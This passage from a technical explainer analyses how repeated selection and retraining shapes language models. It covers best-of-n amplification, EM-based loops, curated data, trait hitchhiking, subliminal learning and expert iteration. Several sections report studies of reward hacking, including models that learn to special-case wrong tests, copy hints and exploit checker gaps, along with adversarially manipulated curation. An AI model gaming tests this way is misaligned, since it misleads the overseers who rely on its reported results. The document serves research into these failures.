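Errors compound over rounds only if they persist. Suppose the judge makes new random errors each round, and one of them gives a top score to a poor answer that belongs at the tenth percentile. Best-of-four makes that answer four times as likely in that round. In the next round, it is probably back at its low rank, where the density ratio is about 0.004, so it loses far more than it gained. If a reward model consistently favours long answers, later rounds reinforce the error instead of correcting it. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels could quickly undo such an error if the new labels revealed it, because the answers it had favoured would then rank low.

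Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so they can produce most bad outputs. Whether those outputs take over depends on exactly where they rank. An output at the 0.999 quantile of the base model becomes about 370 times as likely by the fifth round, but has practically disappeared by the eighth because higher-scoring outputs have displaced it. An error that places a bad answer in the top one in a thousand therefore does its harm in the middle rounds, unless it places the answer at the very top, where the error matters more with every round. Anchoring the model to the fixed base model can limit how far this goes.

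### Demski's remedy

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, encountered the same multiplication while designing a system that improves itself by repeated quantilization. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski considers programs that answer questions, including questions about how to choose their successors. People supply the first trusted distribution over these programs and the first scoring function. The programs selected in each round supply the distribution and scoring function for the next.

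Demski observed that the quantilizer's bound on the risk of catastrophe weakens with each repetition until it no longer limits the risk, and wrote that iterated quantilization "accumulates risk of drift". Part of that risk is specific to the design, because the scoring function changes along with the programs. A quantilizer picks at random from its top fraction of programs, so it may pick one that proposes a poor scoring function. That function then guides the next selection, and the procedure doesn't guarantee a correction.

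As a remedy, Demski suggested searching only among programs close to the current one and requiring each new program to be better than the last, perhaps on several measures at once. If no candidate qualified, the process would stop. Demski also suggested requiring the estimated chance of catastrophe to halve at every step. If the true chance fell that fast, the total over any number of rounds would stay below twice the chance in the first round, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2.

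Demski had not worked out in detail how the risk would accumulate, and acknowledged that the plan depends on the programs' own estimates of danger. Earlier programs evaluate later ones, so a single bad estimate could lead to a catastrophe. The plan also requires that the ability to recognize catastrophes improve from round to round. A loop with an unchanged reward model fails this condition, because the reward model still ranks the harmful answer first in the tenth round.

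## Where the loop leads: maximizing the score

Repeated best-of-n drives a model towards the outputs that its reward model ranks highest. Many other loops of sampling, selecting and retraining also push a model towards high-scoring outputs. The mathematics behind this comes from *expectation-maximization* (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in 1977 as a procedure for fitting a model when part of what produced the data is hidden. In a training loop, the observed fact is that an answer succeeded, and the hidden part is which answer it was.

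### Success as an observed event

Take one prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the model produces output y. Suppose that output y succeeds with probability s(y), which rises with its score. (With an exact checker, s(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.) The model's overall chance of success is

S = Σ p(y) s(y).

Training should make S, or equivalently ln S, as large as possible. The sum runs over far too many outputs to list, so EM works with a lower bound. Let h(y) be any distribution over the same outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by h(y) turns S into an average under h. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

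ln S ≥ Σ h(y) ln [p(y) s(y) / h(y)].

Each round raises this bound in two steps.

1. The *E-step* keeps the model fixed and chooses the h that makes the bound highest. This is h(y) = p(y) s(y) / S, the distribution of the model's outputs given that they succeeded. With this h, the bound equals ln S. In practice, developers sample from the model and weight each output by its chance of success.
2. The *M-step* keeps h fixed and chooses a new model. Only the part Σ h(y) ln p(y) depends on the model, and maximizing it is ordinary fine-tuning on the weighted samples.

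S can't fall from one round to the next, because the bound equals ln S after the E-step, the M-step can only raise the bound, and the new ln S is at least as high as the raised bound. This holds even if fine-tuning finds only a slightly better fit, as long as the samples represent h well.

Suppose a model produces three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they succeed with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Then S is 0.43. After one round with exact retraining, the outputs have probabilities 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42, and S is 0.60. After a second round, S is 0.73. The gain in each round is the variance of s under the current model divided by S, which is 0.072/0.43 = 0.17 in the first round. Improvement stops only when every output the model still produces is equally likely to succeed.

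### From Hinton's procedure to language models

Geoffrey Hinton proposed a learning rule of this kind, the relative payoff procedure, in 1989. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) showed that the rule corresponds to a form of EM, and used this to prove that, under certain conditions, it raises the average reward even when it changes the parameters a lot. Peters and Schaal generalized the idea to robot control in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007). In reward-weighted regression, the robot tries actions, and a new policy is then trained to imitate them in proportion to the reward they earned.

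EM can get stuck at a local optimum. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that reward-weighted regression avoids this if the policy can represent any distribution exactly. They also showed that certain increasing transformations of the reward can change which policy is best, contrary to what researchers had assumed. Exponentiating the reward, for instance, can favour a risky action over a safe one with a higher average reward. An action that always earns 1 has an exponentiated reward of 2.7. An action that earns 0 or 1.9 with equal chances averages only 0.95, but its exponentiated reward averages 3.8. Exponentiating doesn't change which output is best if each output has one fixed score, but it can if raters disagree about an output's score.

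*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) traces STaR, RAFT and other loops that fine-tune language models on their own selected answers back to this early work. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why such loops are stable. The logarithm of a good answer's probability can't rise above zero, so the training objective has a ceiling. Methods that also lower the probability of bad answers have no such ceiling, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely.

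### ReST-EM

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) built ReST-EM, a loop based on the EM derivation. They tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models, training on 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from APPS. In each round, the current model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming task. An automatic check kept mathematics solutions with the right final answer and programs that passed all their tests. The researchers used at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions, starting again from the original base model in every round.

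On MATH, the larger model scored 41 percent on the test problems after two rounds and 41.9 percent after three. To test whether the repeated rounds mattered or only the amount of data, Singh and colleagues also drew three times as many solutions from the base model and trained on them once, which gave 40.3 percent. As in Chaudhry's experiment with counting puzzles, repeated rounds did better, but the gap is again small. Singh and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat their runs, and in another experiment 4,000 training questions gave a slightly worse result than 2,000, which they attributed to variation between runs.

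On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered scores on the test set and on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting to a training set about a third the size of MATH's. The EM guarantee covers only the prompts in the loop, so the lower test scores don't contradict it.

Restarting from the base model helped preserve other skills. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's model, as the earlier method ReST does, APPS results were similar but HumanEval results were much worse.

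### Pass-or-fail filters and relative selection

If retraining is exact, a fixed filter changes the model only in the first round. Best-of-n compares outputs with each other, so it keeps selecting as long as their scores differ. In theory, then, a loop with ReST-EM's pass-or-fail score doesn't change the model any further on a prompt after one round, because the retrained model gives only correct answers and the variance of s is zero.

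Real filtered loops keep improving partly because the model begins to solve prompts it previously failed. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the chance that 32 attempts include a correct solution is only 28 percent. If training on other problems raises the success rate to 5 percent, that chance rises to 81 percent, and the problem will probably contribute to the next training set. On MATH, Singh and colleagues had correct generated solutions for about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems, which left about 2,500 still to solve.

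This depends on generalization. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so practice on one problem can help with another. The fine-tuned models also improved on GSM8K, a set of school math problems they were not trained on. Retraining is also inexact, so a model still gets some of its training problems wrong, and the next round's filter has wrong answers to remove. The largest gains came on problems that the base model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time.

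If scores can take many values, developers can also raise the threshold for passing. In ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues trained several times on each batch of samples, with a higher threshold each time. If scores are only 0 or 1, every threshold between them selects the same answers. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares answers by standardizing each reward against the others in its batch, but if all the answers are correct, they would still receive equal weights.

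Errors in the score also have different effects under the two kinds of selection. A filter multiplies the probability of every passing answer to a prompt by the same factor, so if 1 percent of the passing answers exploit a gap in the checker, that share stays at 1 percent through any number of rounds of exact retraining. Under repeated best-of-n, an exploit that the reward model ranks first eventually makes up nearly all of the answers.

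A filter can still select mostly exploits when a problem is too hard for the model. If the model finds an honest solution once in 10,000 attempts and fools the checker once in 100, about 99 percent of the answers that pass in the first round are exploits. Singh and colleagues saw a related problem when they tried STaR's technique of showing the model the correct answer to difficult problems. The technique produced substantially more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

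### A soft choice among many candidates

People also select outputs by choosing a favourite, and their choices can become training data. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, users pick one to enlarge, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model learns only from such choices. In this analysis, the current model generates n candidates, and a candidate with score r is chosen with probability proportional to e^r. For two candidates, this is the formula reward models use to predict human comparisons.

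As in best-of-n, a round makes an output at most n times as likely. As n grows, the factor by which a round multiplies the probability of output y approaches e^(r(y)) divided by the current model's average of e^r. In this limit, the round is an EM round with s(y) proportional to e^(r(y)).

The EM bound shows how this relates to reinforcement learning. It can be rewritten as the average of ln s under h, minus the KL divergence of h from the current model. Since ln s is now the score plus a constant, the E-step finds the distribution with the highest average score after subtracting a KL penalty. The penalty has a weight of 1 and applies to the distance from the latest model, so the next round starts again from wherever the last one ended. After k rounds the factors have multiplied to give

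new probability ∝ base probability × e^(k r(y)).

Reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight c on the distance from the base model gives each output y a probability proportional to its base probability × e^(r(y)/c). This matches the result of k rounds of selection and retraining when c = 1/k, so ten rounds have the same effect as one optimization with c = 0.1. The same calculation applies to any penalty measured from the previous round's model. If developers use a weight of 0.1 in each of ten rounds and optimize fully each time, they get the same model as one optimization from the base model with a weight of 0.01.

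Ferbach and colleagues also proved a minimum gain per round for any number of candidates:

new average of e^r ≥ old average of e^r + ((n − 1)/n) × (variance of e^r) / e^(r_max),

where r_max is the highest score that the base model can reach. Suppose half of a model's outputs have e^r = 1 and the other half have e^r = 2. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. With four candidates, the formula guarantees a new average of at least 1.59, and the exact result is 1.63. The average can never exceed e^(r_max), so the gains must eventually shrink to nothing, and the variance must shrink with them. In the end all the outputs have the same score, and Ferbach and colleagues proved that it is the highest one.

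The final distribution is the base model restricted to its top-scoring outputs. If three outputs share the top score and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, the loop ends up producing them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. The theorem assumes exact retraining, an unchanging score, and a base model that gives the top-scoring outputs some positive probability. It doesn't involve the gold reward, so it holds whether the score measures quality well or badly.

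Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 pictures and retrained the model on 2,500 selected ones. When the score was an image classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model was producing almost only aeroplanes by the tenth round. They then used the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, a score that doesn't explicitly favour any class. The average score rose as before, but the class proportions became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

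The speed depends on the gaps between scores and on the number of candidates. Suppose a harmful answer has a base probability of one in a million and scores two points above all the others, which are tied. With very many candidates, each round multiplies its odds by e^2, or 7.4, and it makes up more than half of the outputs after seven rounds. With four candidates, the factor is at most 2.8, so reaching half of the outputs takes at least 13 rounds.

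### The shrinking penalty under best-of-n

Best-of-n always takes the top candidate, and its equivalent penalty shrinks much faster. The equivalence that Sessa and colleagues found between best-of-n and reinforcement learning with the reward ln u (the logarithm of an output's quantile) holds when the KL penalty has a weight of 1/(n − 1), because the density ratio n × u^(n−1) equals n × e^((n−1) ln u). Since k rounds of best-of-n equal one best-of-n^k draw, the penalty after k rounds is

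1/(n^k − 1).

For best-of-four, the penalty is 1/3 after one round, 1/15 after two, 1/1,023 after five and less than one in a million after ten. For the soft choice, it is 1, 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10 after the same numbers of rounds.

The two penalties apply to different rewards, so these figures don't show that best-of-four moves the model further. The logarithm of the quantile barely changes near the top of the ranking, so this reward can separate the best outputs only when the penalty is tiny. With normally distributed scores of unit variance, ten rounds of best-of-four raise the average score by 4.9 standard deviations. A soft choice among unlimited candidates raises it by 10, at a distance of 50 nats from the base model.

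With four candidates per round, the soft choice can't get nearly that far. Ten rounds can make an output at most 4^10 times as likely, which limits the KL divergence to 13.9 nats. The 1/k rule is therefore inaccurate for late rounds with few candidates.

The scale of the scores also affects a soft choice, but not best-of-n. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n selects the same candidate. In a soft choice among many candidates, doubling the scores has the same effect as doubling the number of rounds.

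### Raters who differ

People disagree about what makes a good output, so a loop may have no single score to maximize. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* considers two groups with different favourites. Each selection uses the first group's scores with probability w and the second group's with probability 1 − w. If each group gives the other's favourites very low scores, the model settles into a mixture where the first group's favourites have a share close to w and the second group's have the rest.

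This result becomes less precise when the groups' tastes overlap. If w is 0.7 and each group favours the other's top choices at most a tenth as strongly as its own, the first group's share is guaranteed only to fall between 67 and 78 percent. With the same overlap, the top choices of a group that decides fewer than a tenth of the selections are not guaranteed to survive.

The proof also assumes that every output outside the two sets of favourites loses probability in each round, which excludes cases where one of those outputs is a good compromise. Suppose the groups' favourites have settled at their shares, and both groups score some other output within 0.69 points (ln 2) of their own favourites. Selection by both groups then raises that output's probability at the expense of the favourites.

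*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) analyses scores that vary from one rater to another. With many candidates, the loop maximizes the average of e^r over the raters, where r is a rater's score, and this can favour divisive outputs. Suppose every rater gives one answer a score of 1, while half the raters give another answer 2 and the other half give it −0.2. The second answer has a lower mean score (0.9 against 1) but a higher average of e^r (4.1 against 2.7), so the loop favours it. This can't happen if the raters' scores vary in the same way for every output.

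Zhao and colleagues also proved that the end point can be extremely sensitive to the score. If the best output scores 2.00 and the next best 1.99, the final model produces only the first. Adding 0.02 to the second output's score makes the final model produce only that one instead. Mixing original data back in removes this instability. The instability also has less effect over a few rounds than in the limit, because with a soft choice a gap of 0.01 changes the odds between two outputs by only about 10 percent in ten rounds.

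Preferences and training data can also depend on the models themselves. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies loops in which a model's outputs change what its users like, and these new preferences guide the next selection. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) considered models that train on one another's outputs. For a model on its own, a larger share of human-selected data improves the match with its users' preferences. They found that when two models train on each other's outputs, a larger share can worsen the match, because the effects of selection on one model pass to the other and back.

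### Manipulated and mistaken scores

Some raters may deliberately choose bad outputs. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that the effect depends on the covariance between the honest and malicious raters' exponentiated scores. The loop still raises the honest raters' average if the covariance is positive, but the average may fall if it is negative.

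In an experiment on CIFAR-10, simulated users preferred some classes of picture to others. Flipping a random 20 percent of the users' comparisons made progress erratic, but the model still produced a reasonable share of the preferred classes. When an attacker chose which 20 percent to flip, the model ended up producing mainly the classes that users liked least. Adding real pictures to the training data brought the outputs closer to the real pictures, but not to what the users preferred.

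A similar rule applies to honest mistakes. For any fixed measure of quality, the new average after exact retraining is the old model's average of quality multiplied by the density ratio. The density ratio itself averages 1, so

change in average quality = covariance of quality and density ratio under the current model.

The gold reward therefore rises in a round only if the selected outputs tend to be better than the model's current outputs as a whole. A reward model can meet this condition on the base model's outputs but fail it several rounds later, because the covariance depends on which outputs remain.

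## What retraining passes on besides a high score

A reward model picks answers for their scores, but retraining copies whole answers, including their tone, layout, reasoning and mistakes. The covariance formula applies to all of these as well as to quality. But it assumes that the retrained model reproduces the winners exactly. Real models lose some of the selected traits and pick up others that weren't selected.

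### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next under natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for training. Let P(y) be the probability of output y under the current model, s(y) the amount of some trait in it, and w(y) the factor by which training multiplies its probability. The trait's average is T = Σ P(y) s(y). If the trait score of the same output can also change, by Δs(y), the new average is Σ P(y) w(y) [s(y) + Δs(y)]. Subtracting T, and using the fact that w averages 1, gives

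change in T = Cov(w, s) + average of (w × Δs).

The covariance is the *selection term* and the rest is the *transmission term*. For a trait visible in the output itself, such as length, the transmission term is zero, because a text has the same length whichever model wrote it.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers contain a table. Tables don't affect the reward model's scores, but the model tends to use them in its more thorough answers, so the answers with tables all rank in the top half and are spread evenly across it. Best-of-four selection multiplies their share by 1.875, to 18.75 percent. Further rounds raise it to at most 20 percent, because tables are no more common at the very top than elsewhere in the top half. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*.

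Transmission matters for traits measured inside the network. Soubki and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 internal features, patterns of activity that a separate program had learned to pick out. Over the first three updates, the model shifted towards answers that strongly activated one of these features. That shift alone would have raised the feature's average activation by about 0.10, but the feature's response to the same answers weakened by about 0.15, so the average fell.

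In a loop that trains on winners, it helps to divide the change differently. If w is the density ratio of the winners to the current model, then

change in T = Cov(w, s) + (retrained model's average − winners' average).

The covariance is now the effect of selection alone, and the bracket contains everything that retraining loses or adds. The bracket is zero when retraining is exact.

### Learning to follow wrong hints

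Soubki and colleagues first simulated a simple case of hitchhiking, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the reward but was correlated with quality. Training on the reward made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control group, each prompt included a user's guess at the answer, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct option. Each run had 100 updates, and for each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each.

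The researchers showed each model 512 test questions, each with two different wrong hints, and checked whether its answer changed with the hint. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or with no hints.

The questions had four options, so a hint that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a guess. Copying a hint that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing. The model had at most 16 tokens for its answer and probably couldn't do most of the sums reliably, so copying was a good strategy. This shortcut increased the reward, whereas the tables in the earlier example were passed on without increasing it. The reward contained no errors, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem.

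The sum of the estimated selection terms matched the measured change to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always copies the hint. The Price equation is true by algebra, so this agreement mainly shows that a modest sample of answers is enough to apply it. The equation also requires the updated model's probabilities, so it can explain a change but not predict one.

### Forecasting which behaviours will grow

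A forecast needs an assumption about how training turns rewards into probabilities. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) derives one for GRPO. Suppose a fraction π of a model's answers show some behaviour, and their rewards are g standard deviations above those of the other answers to the same prompt. Answers with the behaviour then lie g(1 − π) above the average and the others lie gπ below it. GRPO pushes each kind of answer in proportion to its frequency times its distance from the average, which comes to gπ(1 − π) upwards for the behaviour and the same amount downwards for the alternative. The log-odds of the behaviour, L = ln(π/(1 − π)), therefore change at the rate

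dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant that describes how fast the training method learns. Biologists use similar *replicator equations* for competing variants in a population. A behaviour with positive g grows, one with negative g shrinks, and one with g near zero keeps its starting frequency.

Reflection AI estimated κη from one completed run and measured π and g before training, using a few dozen groups of scored answers. The company tested a version of the equation for the reward itself on 318 training runs. Its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on how well the starting model could do in several attempts. The company reported a less demanding test for individual behaviours, in which the equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The developers used such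 forecasts to design filters and reward changes against unnecessary formatting and answers that followed a rigid template.

In a soft choice with exact retraining and many candidates, a fixed advantage raises a behaviour's log-odds by the same amount in every round. Under GRPO the rise also depends on π(1 − π), which is 0.25 for a behaviour in half of the answers and 0.001 for one in a thousand. If 2κηg equals 1 in the equation, a behaviour takes about 13 units of time to grow from 10 percent to half of the answers, 108 from 1 percent and 1,013 from 0.1 percent. The waiting time under GRPO is therefore roughly proportional to the behaviour's initial rarity, whereas under repeated best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of rarity.

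Rarity would therefore be a much better protection in GRPO, as long as nothing else makes the behaviour more common. Fine-tuning can easily do that. Beam rarely admitted when it didn't know an answer, so before reinforcement learning, Reflection AI fine-tuned it on a small dataset in which two thirds of the examples declined to answer. This was meant to make Beam decline often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce it. An exploit that enters the fine-tuning data by accident would become more common in the same way.

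Geodesic, an AI safety research group, simulated training in a toy model with three possible actions. Exact selection preserves the ratio between two actions that earn the same reward, but in the toy model the more common one gets a larger push at each step until it has almost replaced the other. Geodesic also considered an honest strategy that solves 80 percent of tasks and a hack that always earns the reward. When the hack started out rare, the simulated model learned the honest strategy first, then switched to the hack after enough further training. These results depend on the model having a separate adjustable number for each action, whereas all behaviours in a language model share parameters. Geodesic presents the simulations as illustrations that still need testing.

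### What a finite sample leaves out

The first round samples four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, so the one-in-a-million harmful answer has only a 2 percent chance of appearing. If it appears, the reward model ranks it first, and it becomes one of 5,000 training examples. A model that matched this data exactly would produce it once in 5,000 answers, or 200 times as often as before.

The average increase over many runs is still fourfold, as in the exact calculation, since 2 percent of 200 is 4. But no single run shows a fourfold increase. If the answer is drawn in the first round, it can make up more than half of the outputs after seven rounds instead of ten. If its probability stays at one in a million until it is drawn, about 82 percent of runs will finish ten rounds without drawing it. So a team that repeats the same loop could get a harmless model several times and then a harmful one.

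Chance also removes variety among equally good answers. Suppose a model uses two styles that score equally well, and retraining copies the proportions found among N winners. Each round then multiplies the probability that two random outputs differ in style by 1 − 1/N on average, as happens with neutral genes in a small population. Ten rounds reduce this probability by only 0.2 percent with 5,000 winners, but by 89 percent with five. A loop may have thousands of winners overall but only one for each prompt, so how much variety remains in the answers to a single prompt depends on how much the model generalizes rather than memorizes.

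In Geodesic's simulations, chance and the advantage of the more common action reinforced each other. Runs that started with two equally likely, equally rewarded actions ended with different actions more likely, depending on the first few samples. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced these differences. From some starting points, the exact calculation ended at the honest strategy, but some of the sampled runs ended at the hack.

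### Two ways to miss a target

When a model can't exactly match the distribution of winners (the target), the result depends on which direction of the KL divergence the training method minimizes. *Forward KL* is the average of log(target probability / model probability) over the target's outputs, so it heavily penalizes a model for missing something the target often produces. *Reverse KL* is the average of log(model probability / target probability) over the model's own outputs, so it penalizes the model for producing what the target rarely does.

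In a simple example, 49 percent of the selected letters have a formal greeting and ending, 49 percent have a casual greeting and ending, and 2 percent mix the two. A very weak model has to choose the greeting and ending independently. Under forward KL, it does best by choosing formal or casual with equal probability each time, so half of its letters are mixed. Under reverse KL, it does best by settling on one style, which about 95 percent of its letters then use throughout, and the other style almost disappears. Both styles are equally acceptable to the reward model, so which one survives depends on where training started.

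Fine-tuning on winners minimizes forward KL, estimated from samples. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, proved a simple rule for this case. *Entropy* is the average of −ln(probability) over a model's choices, and it is higher for a more varied model. Once fine-tuning has converged,

model's entropy = target's entropy + remaining KL divergence.

A model that fits the winners imperfectly is therefore more varied than they are. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed a version of the rule on the open OLMo 2 models, whose entropy closely matched their training loss. They conclude that such models tend to assign some probability to text the data doesn't support.

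When selection and retraining are repeated, errors in fitting the selected answers partly undo the selection. The distribution of best-of-four winners is only 0.64 nats from the model that produced them. For a 100-token answer, that is 0.0064 nats per token, so a tiny fitting error per token can be as large as the entire effect of a round of selection.

Reverse KL usually has the opposite effect. Zucchet and Linderman trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to imitate larger ones on mathematics problems. Forward KL raised its entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the practice answers came from the teacher or the student. The source of the answers also affected entropy, but two to three times less. In a simplified model, however, reverse KL also raised entropy when the target was much too complex for the student.

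Losses of variety can build up when each teacher comes from the previous student. Zucchet and Linderman studied *self-distillation*, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees feedback on the task. The feedback makes the teacher's answers less varied, and the student learns to give less varied answers too. On chemistry questions, entropy collapsed when they used reverse KL, and also when they used the constantly changing student as its own teacher. Under the default settings, which mixed forward and reverse KL, a teacher that moved only 5 percent of the way towards the student at each update prevented the collapse. They ran each setting only once.

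Too much variety in a model's answers weakens selection, but too little eventually stops it, because choosing the best of four identical answers has no effect. BOND combines forward and reverse KL divergence to avoid both problems.

### Effects on other prompts

Retraining can also change answers to prompts that were never in the loop. Some of Beam's training tasks rewarded it for asking a simulated user follow-up questions, because the user at first left out necessary information. Reflection AI found that Beam then asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The tasks were sound, and selecting more carefully among their answers would not have helped. The developers reduced the unnecessary questions and clarifications by penalizing them in the reward for conversations.

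The Price equation covers such effects only if the average includes prompts not used in training. A team that measures traits only on its training prompts might find no increase in follow-up questions beyond what the tasks required.

### Traits that survive filtering

A trait can spread even after every example of it is removed from the training data, which is the most direct way to stop it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had several tests, one of them wrong. The model could pass them all only by writing a special case for the wrong test, which the researchers counted as a hack. With a system prompt (a standing instruction) to pass the tests even if this took a special case, the model hacked 28 percent of the time.

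The researchers generated ten solutions per problem with this prompt, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. A language model did most of the checking, and a manual review caught two or three hacks it had missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 146 examples after deleting the instruction to pass the tests. The model then hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction, hacking decreased.

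Filtering selected against hacking, so the increase came from retraining. The likely source is the reasoning written before each solution. Every final solution was honest, but the model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20 percent. Training without the instruction taught the model to think about the tests unprompted. The same data also increased hacking in GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but by less than the examples that kept the instruction.

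Azarbal and colleagues tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why current leading models hack. Most loops use the same prompt for sampling and training, and hacking fell under that condition. The result matters more for developers who generate answers with a special prompt and then leave it out during training. One reader described this as a known way to build the prompt's effect into the model. Readers also suggested training on the code without the reasoning, which would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning.

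One model can pass a trait to another even through training data that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues named this effect *subliminal learning* in 2025. In one example, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything besides correctly formatted numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that this filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the data. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

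Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per dataset and found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* sets its size. Before training, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 50.4 percent. At rank 256 the figure was 22 percent, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the original parameters instead.

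The effect also depended on the system prompt. The 50.4 percent fell to 12.9 percent when the researchers tested the same model without the system prompt it had during training. With a different system prompt in both training and testing, the figure reached up to 97.9 percent. The researchers found no effect for dolphins at any rank, and none in Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies there.

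Other experiments used ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased sentences, and strict filters removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning or hinted at the trait. Two of five animal preferences still passed strongly to the student, two passed weakly and one did not pass. The effect is usually strongest between models of the same family. However, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that, under certain conditions, positive sentiment about subjects such as New York City or Ronald Reagan passed between families through normal-looking text.

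A training loop favours such transfer because the teacher and the student are versions of the same model, even when developers restart from the base model in every round. There is little sign that the effect grows by itself. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* repeated the transfer over several generations of models for seven traits, and each trait weakened or stayed about the same. In the few runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. But nothing in that chain selected for the traits. If the reward model also favours answers with a trait, selection in each round can amplify what the data has carried over.

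## The same loop in board games, where the score can be trusted

Programs that play Go and chess have run this loop of selection and retraining over millions of games and have become better at winning, which is what their developers wanted. The rules determine who won, so the score of a finished game contains no error for repeated selection to amplify.

### Expert iteration in Hex

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the name "expert iteration" and tested the method on the board game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain.

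The method combines a fast player with a slow one. The fast player, called the *apprentice*, is a neural network that looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability. The slow player, the *expert*, is a search program that explores what might follow each move. One round has three steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a varied set of positions.
2. The expert runs 10,000 simulations from each position and records how often it tried each move.
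3. A new network learns to predict these proportions, and the expert uses that network to guide its next searches.

The expert uses *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that did well in earlier simulations or that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it plays random moves until the game ends, then adds the result to the record of every move along the path. The search tries good moves more often, so a move's share of the simulations indicates how strong it is.

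Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to imitate a plain search, one without a network to guide it. Playing without any search, this network won 87 of 162 games against the program it had imitated. A search guided by the network then beat the plain search in 97 percent of games. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56 percent against the original. Retraining had stored the result of a long search in a network that runs quickly, so the next search could start from that result. Networks from later rounds, playing without search, comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds.

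### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind developed the same method independently and used about 100,000 times as much computation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its program AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned from no human games. The program's network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the game's result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search uses v to evaluate new positions, so it doesn't have to play random moves to the end of the game.

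The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. For each position, training then minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

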